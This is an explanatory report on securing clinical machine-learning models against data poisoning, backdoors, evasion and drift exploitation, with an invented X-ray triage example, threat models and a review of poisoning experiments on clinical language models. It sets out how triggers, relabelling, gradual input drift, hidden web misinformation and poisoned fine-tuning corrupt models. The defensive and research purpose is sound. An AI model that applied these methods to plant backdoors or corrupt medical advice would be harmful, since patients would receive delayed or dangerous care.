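# Secure by design for clinical AI: protecting models from data poisoning and drift exploitation

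## Clinical models, their lifecycle and the meaning of secure by design

A clinical model is a machine-learning model whose output informs diagnosis, triage, treatment or documentation. Some move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's reading list. Others draft consultation notes or estimate which ward patients will deteriorate overnight. Engineers build such a model from a large collection of past cases rather than writing its rules by hand. They choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable values, called parameters, and a training program tunes those values until the model's outputs match the answers in the past cases.

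Two weaknesses follow from building software this way. Anyone who can change the past cases can change the model, and doing so deliberately is called data poisoning. The model may also fit next year's patients less well because patients, equipment and medical practice change, a problem called drift. Drift mostly happens without an attacker, but an attacker can cause it or disguise an attack as drift. Secure by design is the principle that security is a requirement from the first design decision, and that a product's maker, rather than its customer, is responsible for it.

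This section and later ones use an invented example, in which a manufacturer sells a chest X-ray triage model. The manufacturer trained the model on one million images from 20 hospitals, an average of 50,000 from each, and retrains it every quarter with newer images from the same hospitals. The model scores each incoming X-ray for findings that need quick attention, such as a collapsed lung, and the reading list shows high scores first. A radiologist still reads every image, so the harm from a wrong score is mostly delay. For example, a patient with a collapsed lung might wait behind 40 routine X-rays.

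### The lifecycle

Industry and regulators already divide the life of a medical device into stages. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of national regulators that works towards common rules, and its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers AI-enabled devices from design to decommissioning. For medical devices and health software in general, the US health sector has used the *Medical Device and Health IT Joint Security Plan* (2024) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry advisory body that the US government recognises. The plan goes from concept through risk management, supplier management, design and testing to maintenance. It has no separate chapter for gathering or labelling training data, the steps a poisoner would target, so a clinical model needs a finer division at the start. Each of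 the following nine stages contains at least one decision that affects security.

1. Data collection: the manufacturer decides which hospitals may supply images, through what channel, and with what provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where each image came from and what anyone did to it.
2. Labelling: the manufacturer decides who or what assigns the correct answer to each image (radiologists, or a program that reads old reports) and who checks the result.
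3. Training: the manufacturer decides which code, computers and ready-made components to trust, and which staff can alter them.
4. Validation: the manufacturer chooses the test images, and has to keep them out of reach of anyone who could also touch the training images.
5. Authorisation: the regulator decides what security evidence it wants to see, and which later changes need a new review.
6. Deployment: the hospital decides where the model sits on its network, which systems may send it images, and who can replace the model file.
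7. Monitoring: manufacturer and hospital agree what to measure, and against which reference dataset, the stored data that serve as the standard for "normal".
8. Retraining: the manufacturer decides which new images enter the training set and what a new version must prove before it replaces the old one.
9. Retirement: both decide when support ends, and what happens to leftover model copies, stored images and network connections.

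Responsibility moves from the manufacturer to the hospital over the lifecycle. Health-ISAC, through which health companies and hospitals share information on cyber threats, uses four phases for devices in general. Its *Exploring the Cybersecurity Roles of Manufacturers and Healthcare Organizations* has the manufacturer make the device secure by design in the development phase, while the hospital should assess the risk more often as the device approaches the end of its support. This works well for a device that is finished when it leaves the factory, but the triage model is never finished. Four times a year it returns from its eighth stage to its first, so the manufacturer has to keep the channel it opened to collect the original million images open for as long as the product is on sale, and a careless decision about that channel does damage again each quarter.

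### Data poisoning and evasion

The mathematics of training shows what a poisoner gets hold of. Given n examples, each an image xᵢ with a label yᵢ, the training program looks for the parameters θ that make the average error as small as possible:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output for image i, and L is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. An attacker who controls m of the n examples controls m terms of the sum. The program is designed to reduce all the terms and cannot distinguish the attacker's from the rest. In the triage example, 1,000 altered images would be 0.1% of the training set, but 2% of what an average hospital contributes. Experiments are needed to determine whether so small a share can affect the model.

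Attackers may use those m terms for different aims. The crudest is to make the model less accurate at everything by swapping labels at random or adding junk images. The manufacturer has a fair chance of noticing this, because the new version will do badly on the validation images if those are clean. An attacker can instead cause a targeted error in one kind of case, for example by relabelling collapsed lungs as normal only in images of elderly women. Overall performance barely changes, so the manufacturer finds the damage only if it breaks its results down by that group.

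A backdoor is harder to find than either. The attacker adds training images that contain a chosen trigger, such as a small bright square in one corner, and labels all of them "not urgent". The model learns the ordinary task from the other images, but it also learns to give a low score to any image with the square, whatever the lungs look like. A validation set without the trigger cannot reveal the backdoor, because the model behaves normally on every image in it.

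Evasion, unlike data poisoning, alters an input at the time of use and leaves the training data and parameters unchanged, although news reports often treat the two as the same attack. Formally, θ stays fixed and the attacker looks for a change δ, small enough to escape attention, for which f_θ(x + δ) is wrong. TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* quotes a passage from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2026 guide to AI governance that lists model evasion and data poisoning as separate vulnerabilities.

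Evasion and poisoning need different defences. An evader has to tamper with each image on its way to the model and can do no more harm after losing that access. A poisoner needs access only once, possibly years earlier and elsewhere, and the damage remains in every copy of the model until the manufacturer replaces it. Checks on incoming images may help against evasion, but they do nothing about a model that was already poisoned when it was installed.

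Attacks on training and attacks on a deployed model can overlap. A backdoor needs both a poisoned training set and, later, an input containing the trigger. If a model is retrained quarterly, an image that someone altered in March to fool the current version may become part of the training set in April if it is archived with the wrong label.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change, after training, in the inputs a model receives or in how they relate to the correct answer. Let X be the input (here the X-ray image) and Y the correct answer (whether the patient has a finding that needs urgent reading). P(X) describes which images arrive and how often, P(Y) is how common urgent findings are, and P(Y|X) is the probability of an urgent finding given a particular image. The model is trained to estimate P(Y|X) from past pairs of X and Y, but any of these three distributions can change after training.

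Suppose first that a hospital buys new X-ray detectors that produce images with finer grain and stronger contrast. This changes P(X), the distribution of the model's inputs. The lungs are the same, and a radiologist would give the same answers as before, but the model's scores may be poor because the new images differ from those it was trained on. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

A change in P(Y) alone, or label shift, occurs when a disease becomes more or less common while sick and healthy patients each look as they did before. For example, a winter outbreak of pneumonia might raise the share of urgent films from 5% to 15%. If a model's scores were accurate at the old rate, 30% of the images it scored at 0.30 were urgent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that each image is urgent rise by a factor of (0.15/0.85) ÷ (0.05/0.95), about 3.4. An image that the unchanged model still scores at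 0.30 now has a true probability of about 59%. If the reading list gives priority only to scores above 0.50, that patient waits in the ordinary queue although the film is more likely urgent than not.

In the third case, called concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, the hospitals might adopt a new guideline under which a small collapsed lung in a stable patient no longer needs urgent treatment. The same image would then have a different correct answer, and the model's score for it would be too high. Because the images have not changed, detecting this drift requires new labels, which tend to arrive weeks after the scan, if at all.

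The three names describe where a change starts, but a change in one distribution can alter the others. P(Y|X)·P(X) and P(X|Y)·P(Y) are two ways of writing the same joint probability, so the pneumonia outbreak also changes P(X) and P(Y|X). P(X) changes because more sick-looking films arrive, and the jump from 30% to 59% is the change in P(Y|X).

### Drift exploitation

The term "drift exploitation" is much less settled than the others. The Health Sector Coordinating Council listed it as a threat in 2025 but did not define it. The most useful reading covers an attacker who causes drift on purpose, or uses natural drift as cover, to degrade or steer a model.

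An attacker could cause drift without making any conspicuous change. In the triage example, an intruder on the server that forwards images from the scanners could raise the contrast slightly each week, so that no single image looks odd. After some months the inputs would lie well outside the range of the training data, and the model's scores would get worse at that hospital. If those images then entered the next training set, the intruder would also be influencing the model's parameters, and the attack would have become a form of poisoning. Drift exploitation targets the whole stream of images, whereas evasion seeks a wrong answer on a particular image.

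An attacker who uses natural drift as cover does not have to change the stream, only to time the attack well. Suppose one of the 20 hospitals installs new detectors in the same quarter in which an attacker slips altered images into its archive. The manufacturer's monitoring raises an alarm, and the engineers call the hospital, learn about the new detectors and accept them as the explanation, although they account for only part of the change.

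Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for drift, but even when it is the right response it can help an attacker, because an attacker with current access to a hospital can reach that data. If a manufacturer retrains automatically whenever accuracy falls, an attacker who can lower accuracy can also start a training run.

### Federated learning and pretrained models

Not every manufacturer pools its images in one place. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the resulting parameters to a central server. The server combines them, typically as an average weighted by the number of images:

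w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

where wₖ are the parameters from hospital k and nₖ is its number of images. The server sends the average back, and the cycle repeats many times. Patient images never leave the hospital, which is the main attraction. The cost to security is that the manufacturer can no longer look at the training data. With 20 hospitals of equal size each one has 5% of the weight in the average, and a compromised hospital is free to send any parameters it likes, including ones that no honest training run would have produced.

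With pretrained models, the problem of trust starts earlier. A foundation model is a large model that its developer has trained on a broad collection of data, often from the open internet, for others to adapt. A manufacturer can train one further on a comparatively small set of chest X-rays, which is cheaper than training a model from scratch. But the manufacturer also inherits whatever was in the original data, which it usually did not collect and may be unable to inspect. If the triage model were built this way, part of stage one of the lifecycle would have taken place inside another company, before the manufacturer had decided to build anything.

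### From secure software to secure models

Secure by design began as a principle for ordinary software. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published a paper on it, which they expanded that October. They complained that software makers shipped products with well-understood types of flaws and left customers to patch, configure and monitor them. The agencies asked manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security, to be open about flaws, and to make senior executives responsible for the result. For example, a device can require its owner to set a password at installation instead of shipping with a factory password that every unit shares.

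The UK National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and agencies from other countries applied the idea to AI that November in "Guidelines for secure AI system development". The guidelines' four parts cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The American Hospital Association notified its members the week the guidelines came out. In the notice, John Riggi, the association's national adviser for cybersecurity and risk, argued that the best protection was for developers to follow secure by design closely and work with the people who use their systems. The association has an interest in putting the burden on developers, but Riggi also recommended that hospitals form multidisciplinary committees to assess AI risks, starting when they buy a system.

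Moving secure by design from software to models is a bigger change than the shared name suggests. A software company can, at least in principle, read every line of code that determines how its product behaves, whereas the triage model's behaviour comes largely from a million images that 20 other organisations made and stored. The manufacturer can accept responsibility for the outcome, as CISA asks, but it cannot secure the archive of a hospital it does not run. It can, however, control how the model depends on those hospitals, for instance by capping any one hospital's influence and refusing images without provenance. Both measures are easy to adopt on the first day of the project and difficult once three years of unmarked images are in the training set, which is probably the best argument for applying the principle to clinical models at all.

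### The health sector's own guide

The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) set out to turn the general principle into instructions for device makers. Its Cybersecurity Working Group has more than 480 member organisations, including hospitals, insurers, device manufacturers and government agencies. In October 2024 the group set up an AI task group of 115 organisations, which divided the work into five streams: education, cyber operations, governance, secure by design, and third-party risk.

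The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025), which the task group published on 11 November 2025, has one page on each stream. The secure-by-design page covers AI-enabled medical devices and names, but does not define, three emerging threats: data poisoning, model manipulation and drift exploitation. Model manipulation presumably means tampering with the trained model directly, for example by replacing the file that holds its parameters. The page also calls for defences that fit existing US guidance, for cooperation between engineers, security staff, regulatory specialists and clinicians, and for AI bills of materials, which list the models and datasets inside a product.

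The council promised four deliverables:

- guidance with practical recommendations for building security into AI-enabled devices from the outset;
- a taxonomy for identifying, categorising and assessing AI security risks;
- short briefs for particular roles, such as developers, product managers and security teams;
- educational material.

The page shows only that a broad group of health organisations considered these threats serious enough to plan guidance on them. It contains no incidents, experiments or estimates of how often any of the three occurs. An editor at 24x7, a trade magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment, called the preview "both useful and unfinished", which seems fair.

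The guidance is behind schedule. The council said in the preview that it would publish the documents one after another from January through the first quarter of 2026, and TechTarget's *HSCC previews upcoming AI cybersecurity guidance* reported the same schedule. The council's web page for the preview, *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025), gave only "2026". Two of the five streams have since produced full guides. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026) announced the first on 15 April, together with a glossary of AI terms, and the governance guide followed on 1 June. The release for the governance guide, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), lists data poisoning, adversarial attacks and "model drift" among the AI-specific cyber risks but does not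 mention drift exploitation.

The council's *Cybersecurity Working Group Q1 2026 Report* (2026), drawn up in April, did not list the secure-by-design guide among the publications expected in the second or third quarter. The guide reappeared in July, when the *Cybersecurity Working Group Q2 2026 Report* (2026) listed "AI Secure by Design" under publications for the third and fourth quarters.

As of early October there is no sign that the third guide has been released. That month the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the US health department that works with the council, wrote in *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) that the council had published two guides that year on the security of "Super Intelligence", its term for AI. It named the guides on third parties and governance. This is decent evidence that the third guide is still to come, but ASPR was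 writing about organisations that deploy AI and might have left out a guide for manufacturers. For now, manufacturers looking for the sector's advice on drift exploitation have only one line in a preview.

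## Threat analysis: where an attacker could corrupt a clinical model

Manufacturers can start looking for weak points before the council's guide is published, because device makers have built threat models for years. A threat model is a structured account of a system's assets and entry points, its possible attackers, and the attacks open to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, funded the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which teaches the method using fictional devices. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, wrote it with MDIC, a consortium for medical device innovation.

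The playbook is built around four questions: what the team is making, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the analysis was good enough. Engineers usually begin with a data flow diagram, which shows every place that stores or processes data and every movement between them. They mark a trust boundary wherever data pass from one party's control to another's, because the recipient cannot be sure what happened to the data earlier.

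Engineers can look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Poisoning is a form of tampering. Repudiation, where someone changes data and can later deny it, deserves nearly as much attention, because an investigator who can't tell who altered one image doesn't know which other images to distrust. Engineers can also draw an attack tree, which starts from a harm, such as a collapsed lung left in the ordinary queue, and branches back to the events that could cause it. They then decide whether to eliminate, reduce, accept or transfer each threat.

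### A threat model for the X-ray example

In the triage example, images go from the scanner to the hospital's archive and on to the manufacturer's intake store. Annotators add labels, training computers turn the labelled images into a model file, and the manufacturer sends that file to its customers. Each customer's server forwards new images to the model, which returns a score to the reading list. Every quarter the 20 supplying hospitals send newer images to the manufacturer, so the diagram contains a loop.

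The most obvious trust boundaries are the 20 links between those hospitals and the manufacturer. Others lie where outside software enters the training computers, where a labelling contractor returns its work, and where an update reaches a customer's network. Next to each data store, the team lists everyone who can write to it. A hospital may already have a list of who can read patient data, compiled for privacy reviews, but an attacker needs write access to poison the data.

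| Stage | Entry point | Who has access | Possible harm | First control to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Image archives at the 20 hospitals | Radiology technicians, archive administrators, research staff | Wrong scores for one patient group at every customer | Provenance for each image and a cap on each hospital's share |
| Labelling | Labelling tool, and old reports that supply labels | Annotators, contractors, authors of reports | Model learns that an urgent finding is routine | Independent second reading of a random sample |
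| Training | Pretrained models and software libraries | Outside developers and anyone who takes over their accounts | Backdoor in every copy of the model | Verified, fixed versions listed in an AI bill of materials |
| Training | Training computers and cloud accounts | Engineers, cloud administrators | Direct changes to data, code or parameters | Minimum access for each person and a log of changes |
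| Validation | Test images and their labels | Engineers who also handle training data | A damaged model passes its tests | Separate storage under separate staff |
| Deployment | Model file and update channel | Release staff, hospital IT staff | A substituted model gives wrong scores | Digital signature that the device checks before loading |
| Deployment | Server that forwards images | Hospital IT staff, service technicians | Late readings at one hospital | Authenticated connections and integrity checks |
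| Monitoring | Reference dataset and alarm limits | Monitoring staff on both sides | Real drift raises no alarm | Two-person approval for any change |
| Retraining | New images and labels each quarter | Everyone in the first two rows | Damage spreads with the next version | Quarantine for new data and a fixed test before release |
| Retirement | Leftover model copies and open accounts | Former staff and suppliers | An intruder studies the old model to attack its successor | Deletion of copies and closure of accounts |

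Authorisation has no row because the regulator reads the manufacturer's evidence but does not write to any of these stores.

The team still has to rank the rows by severity, which depends partly on how many images an attack can reach. Suppose 200 hospitals run the model and each takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year. Each quarterly version then scores 2.5 million images, while an intruder on one hospital's forwarding server can reach only 12,500 in that time. Severity also depends on how clinicians use the score. If a hospital began letting the model clear normal films without a radiologist, an attack that now causes delay could leave a collapsed lung undiagnosed, and the team would have to rank the rows again.

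Practitioners find threat modelling hard. *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 medical device security experts about how they build threat models. The experts regarded patient safety as critical, but it was unclear how to fit it into the security analysis. The paper recommends that threat-modelling tools explicitly prompt users to consider harm to many patients at once, and that teams use clinical workflows to set priorities. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common the difficulty is, but both recommendations suit a model that one manufacturer trains and hundreds of hospitals run.

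Risk managers normally multiply an event's harm by its probability. A threat model can show that an attack path exists and that no control blocks it, but not how likely someone is to use it. Counting attacks requires incident records, which miss attacks that nobody noticed. The ranking by harm is therefore a sensible order for fixes, but it doesn't show which attack is most likely.

### Insiders and suppliers

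Most people in the table's third column have legitimate access. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats such insiders as the main threat. The attacker it describes can add samples during routine work and knows roughly what kind of model will be trained on them, but cannot access the model's code, the training computers or the deployed system. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts, research coordinators and people who maintain health records fit this description.

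Firewalls and passwords do little against someone whose job is to add data. But the manufacturer can limit how much any one person contributes, record who contributed what, and have someone else check a sample of the data. Building the model inside a hospital does not remove the problem. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the hospital's own staff can poison an in-house model just as easily, and that the hospital will probably still depend on outside software and pretrained models.

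An attack through a supplier can do damage on a larger scale. The MITRE discussion paper *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who taints training data in a cloud service while a device is still in development, so that every unit later carries the result. The paper draws on a literature review and interviews with manufacturers, hospitals, consultants and security vendors. To show how far trouble at a supplier can spread, it cites a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, which affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. That attack made a service unavailable but did not poison a model, so it is evidence only of how widely an attack on a supplier can be felt.

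The manufacturer may also have trouble checking a cloud supplier's security, because the supplier sets the rules for testing its systems. Chase and colleagues suggest using contracts to settle who secures which layer, and including cloud and AI components in the device's threat model. They also recommend the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires.

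Their distinction between locked and adaptive models is especially useful here. A locked model learns offline and stays fixed until the next version, so the manufacturer can test each version on the same images. An adaptive model keeps learning during use, so it may skip that test and be exposed to poisoned data for longer. The triage model is locked between quarterly releases, and the manufacturer would lose a useful checkpoint by switching to continuous learning. None of the interviews covered model retirement.

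Open-source libraries are harder to manage by contract. In *Threat modeling is very formal*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues found that almost all the open-source developers they studied did threat modelling ad hoc, because that was easy and flexible. Informal analysis may be good, but it may leave the manufacturer with no document to review when deciding whether to trust a component.

### Eight poisoning scenarios

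Abtahi and colleagues selected 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025, identified the common findings and applied them to eight invented healthcare cases. They ran no attacks, but rated their confidence in each case and estimated how long detection would take.

| Target | Attacker's access | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector for X-rays | Insider at the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
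| Language model that advises on treatment | Insider who can submit training feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduling program | Insider who can submit false feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model from federated learning | One compromised institution | Over 1 year | Medium |
| AI note-taker, and models that learn from its notes | 200–500 recruits who pose as patients | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
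| Organ allocation model | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage model for a crisis | Insider with old triage records | Over 1 year | Low |
| Foundation model for many hospitals | Vendor insider, competitor or state | Over 1 year | Medium |

No scenario received a "high" rating, which requires direct support from studies relevant to healthcare. "Medium" means support from similar work in other fields, and "low" means extrapolation with considerable uncertainty. The fake-patient scheme, estimated to cost $20,000 to $200,000, has no precedent.

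The paper's best-known claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to corrupt a model, whatever the size of the training set. If that held for the triage model, 250 images would be enough, which is 0.025% of its million training images and 0.5% of one hospital's average contribution. The paper takes its measurements from other groups' laboratory experiments. For image models, it reports success rates of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned samples. Those experiments mostly used standard collections of everyday pictures, with some medical images. The success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produced the attacker's chosen behaviour.

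One reason the count of poisoned images matters more than their share, at least for a backdoor, is that clean images do not contain the trigger. If only the attacker's images have a bright square in the corner, no other image weakens the association the model learns from them. Abtahi and colleagues point out that training also repeats the data, so a model that sees 250 poisoned samples in each of three to five passes has 750 to 1,250 exposures to them. That explanation is incomplete because the clean images are repeated just as often, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

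That reason does not apply to an attack on a group of patients, such as the one in the pneumonia scenario. Suppose 5,000 of the million triage images show urgent findings in elderly women. If an attacker relabels 250 of them as routine, the other 4,750 are still labelled correctly, and a model that fits the data well should lower its scores for such images by only about 5%. The attacker would probably need to alter many more images, or use some feature that distinguishes the altered ones. So the 100 to 500 range is a reasonable planning figure for backdoors, but the paper does not establish it for errors that depend on age, sex or ethnicity.

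The detection times are even weaker evidence. Abtahi and colleagues say that these times come from expert judgement. None is based on a known poisoning of a clinical model. The figures also vary within the paper. The abstract gives 6 to 12 months as common, a later passage gives 6 to 24, and the discussion of limitations uses 12 to 24 as an assumption.

### The proposed defences

MEDLEY, the defence that Abtahi and colleagues develop furthest, runs several different models on the same case and shows clinicians where the models disagree, instead of merging the answers into one. Some disagreement is normal. According to the paper, even expert radiologists disagree in 3% to 5% of cases. A hospital would therefore measure its ordinary level of disagreement first and then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise for one group of patients.

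For the triage model, this could mean comparing the current version with the two before it and with another company's product. But the three versions cover only nine months, so poisoned data that entered the training set more than a year ago would have affected all of them. A competitor's model would help unless both companies had started from the same poisoned foundation model. Two of the paper's authors helped create MEDLEY, which the paper describes as untested, with unknown computing costs and false-alarm rates.

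MEDLEY is one part of a larger scheme that also covers governance, testing and model design. The paper's main recommendation against the compromised institution in federated learning is Byzantine-robust aggregation, a family of methods that limit how far a few dishonest participants can move the combined model. This recommendation is best read as a minimum, because the attack in the scenario succeeds despite such methods, and the paper elsewhere calls them inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

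Dynasmile, a program for analysing smiles in orthodontics, converts video into 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements, so an anatomically impossible result stands out. A triage model could similarly mark the edge of a collapsed lung instead of giving only a score. That would help a radiologist recognise some wrong answers, but a missed collapse would still look like a normal result.

### False data at the time of use

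*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the connections between devices. It studies false data that reach a model during use, not poisoned training data. Its method, STPA-Sec, treats an accident as a failure of control over a whole system, even if no single part has broken.

Their main example is an app that recommends insulin doses. The analyst goes through five steps:

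1. Name the unacceptable loss, here serious harm to the patient.
2. Identify a hazard that could lead to it, here dangerously low blood sugar.
3. Find the control action involved, which is the insulin dose.
4. Work out when that action becomes unsafe, for example when the app receives a false glucose reading.
5. Set a constraint that prevents it, such as refusing readings from a source the app cannot authenticate.

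The group used a language model to help write out a nine-step path from a weakness in a patient's home router to a wrong dose. The scenario is hypothetical, and the group reports no test on a working device. It is useful to a manufacturer because the weak point is in equipment that someone else made and the patient installed.

In earlier work, the group had examined 15 machine-learning devices by hand and judged 11 of them vulnerable to false data, which could cause harm ranging from loss of vision to death. They based this judgement on known flaws in the devices' surroundings, such as cameras, operating systems and wireless links. Mitra and colleagues also found more than 1,460 adverse event reports to the FDA about machine-learning devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Poor image quality was the most common named problem, with 421 reports, and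 103 reports concerned false negatives. These reports show that bad inputs are an everyday problem for such devices, but not that anyone caused the problems on purpose.

Members of the same group have since automated much of the analysis. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a device's documents, looks up known flaws in the technologies it finds there, and uses a language model to write attack scenarios. In tests on five FDA-cleared devices, an average of 63.2% of the flaws it retrieved were relevant, so an analyst would have to discard more than a third. The scenarios scored 95.3% for accuracy, but a language model graded them.

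Hallajiyan and colleagues overstate the tool's output when they describe it as all possible ways to inject false data. Their precision figures measure how much of the output was right, not how much the tool missed. The tool uses only the ten most recent records for a given search, so it could miss an older flaw in an old device. A database of software flaws also has no entry for a technician who is allowed to add images to an archive, so the manufacturer still needs a list of who can write to each store to identify insider threats.

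### Privacy law and rare diseases

Investigating suspected poisoning may require records that are hard to combine under privacy laws, chiefly HIPAA, which protects health records in the United States, and the GDPR, the European Union's general law on personal data. Abtahi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the fake-patient scheme, in which each visit looks legitimate and only a comparison across patients would reveal the coordination. But a hospital may feel unable to justify that comparison without evidence that only the comparison can provide.

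The abstract and conclusions make the conflict sound sharper than the legal discussion does. Both laws allow some processing for healthcare operations or security, and the paper, which states that it is not legal advice, describes the obstacles as operational hurdles that a hospital can overcome. According to the paper, many hospitals avoid large searches across identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by agreeing with each hospital, before any incident, who may trace a suspicious image back to its patient and on what grounds.

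Shared records matter more for rare diseases. Suppose a finding appears in one chest X-ray in 10,000, so a hospital with 50,000 images a year sees five cases. A sound model misses 10% of them and a poisoned one misses 40%. The hospital would expect two misses from the poisoned model, but a sound model would also miss two or more about 8% of the time, so two misses would not prove that the model was poisoned. Across 20 such hospitals there would be 100 cases, with about 10 misses from the sound model and 40 from the poisoned one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

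A rare finding may be easier to poison than a common one. If a training set of a million images contained only about 100 examples of the finding, an attacker could mislabel about half of them by changing 50 labels.

Even a clear difference in performance between groups would not prove an attack, because bias can arise without an attacker. Abtahi and colleagues note that for decades a standard estimate of kidney function included a correction for race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until it was removed in 2022. An investigator who finds that a model does badly for one group therefore has to rule out ordinary bias and drift before concluding that the data was poisoned, which may be impossible without provenance for the training images.

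## Experiments that poisoned clinical models

Abtahi and colleagues did not attack any models, so the evidence that poisoning works comes from researchers who trained models on corrupted data and measured the result. Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues did this for healthcare in 2015. Finlayson and colleagues introduced many more readers to attacks on medical AI with a 2019 article in *Science*, although it was about evasion, not poisoning. Experiments since then have used larger models and mostly tested backdoors. Their success rates are hard to compare because the experiments assume attackers who control very different things.

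### False medical text in language models

Developers usually train a language model in two steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Almost anyone can publish a web page that ends up in pretraining data, but few people can edit the examples a medical software company uses for fine-tuning.

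In a study that *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. They added AI-generated medical misinformation to it, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where they work. A real attacker would publish false articles online before a web crawler's next visit, and could hide them from human readers in a page's invisible code.

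The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8%. This could be a relative increase, from 100 harmful answers to about 105, or a rise in percentage points, with about five more of every 100 answers being harmful. Either effect is small compared with backdoors that work on nearly every input containing the trigger. But this attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about a poisoned topic might get a false answer.

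Attacks on fine-tuning require more access and have produced larger effects. In an early example, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) used BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text, and 65,000 de-identified notes on breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. The attacker could add training examples but could not see or change the model. Each poisoned example was a fluent answer containing a planted word, such as mesna where the correct answer was the painkiller Tylenol. Mesna is a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy. The poisoned models used the planted words much more often than clean ones did.

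In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on GPT-4o, GPT-4 and several open models. They took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care patients at one Boston hospital, and used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each note they generated a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions: whether the patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which tests to order. Their attacker fine-tunes the model and then passes it on to others, and so can make any number of the training examples harmful.

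| Advice from GPT-4o on the 200 test notes | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommended a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommended an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The team also varied the proportion of harmful examples, and the advice got worse as it rose. For X-rays and CT scans, the decline levelled off only at about 75% (750 of the 1,000 examples), a far higher proportion than one part in 100,000.

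### Count versus percentage

Researchers have usually described the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) did. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is the right measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attacker could write anything in these documents but controlled nothing else.

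With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the attack was about equally effective on both.

Suppose the triage manufacturer grows from 20 hospitals to 200, and its training set from one million images to ten million. An attacker's 250 images then fall from 0.025% of the set to 0.0025%. If success depended on the percentage, the attacker would now need 2,500 images, and growth would protect the model. If success depends on the count, 250 images are still enough, and growth helps the attacker because each added hospital is another way in. Capping each hospital's share does little against such an attack. A cap of 5% of the original million images still allows one hospital to send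 50,000, which is 200 times as many as the attacker needs.

A simplified calculation shows how the count could matter more than the percentage. The training program works through the data in batches of B examples. After each batch it moves the parameters by a small step size, η, times the average of the directions that would reduce the error on each example. If g is that direction for a poisoned example, then m poisoned examples together move the parameters, in one pass through the data, by about

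m × ηg / B

The dataset size, n, does not appear in the calculation. A larger dataset adds clean examples, but these do little to oppose a backdoor because they lack the trigger. The calculation leaves out some effects, including the gradual loss of old associations during later training. For example, in a second experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly reduced the attack's success.

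Without a trigger, clean examples work against the poisoned ones, as with the relabelled X-rays of elderly women in the previous section. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the clean and poisoned examples contained the same question about similar patients. This probably explains much of the gap between 250 poisoned documents in a vast collection and 750 poisoned examples out of 1,000.

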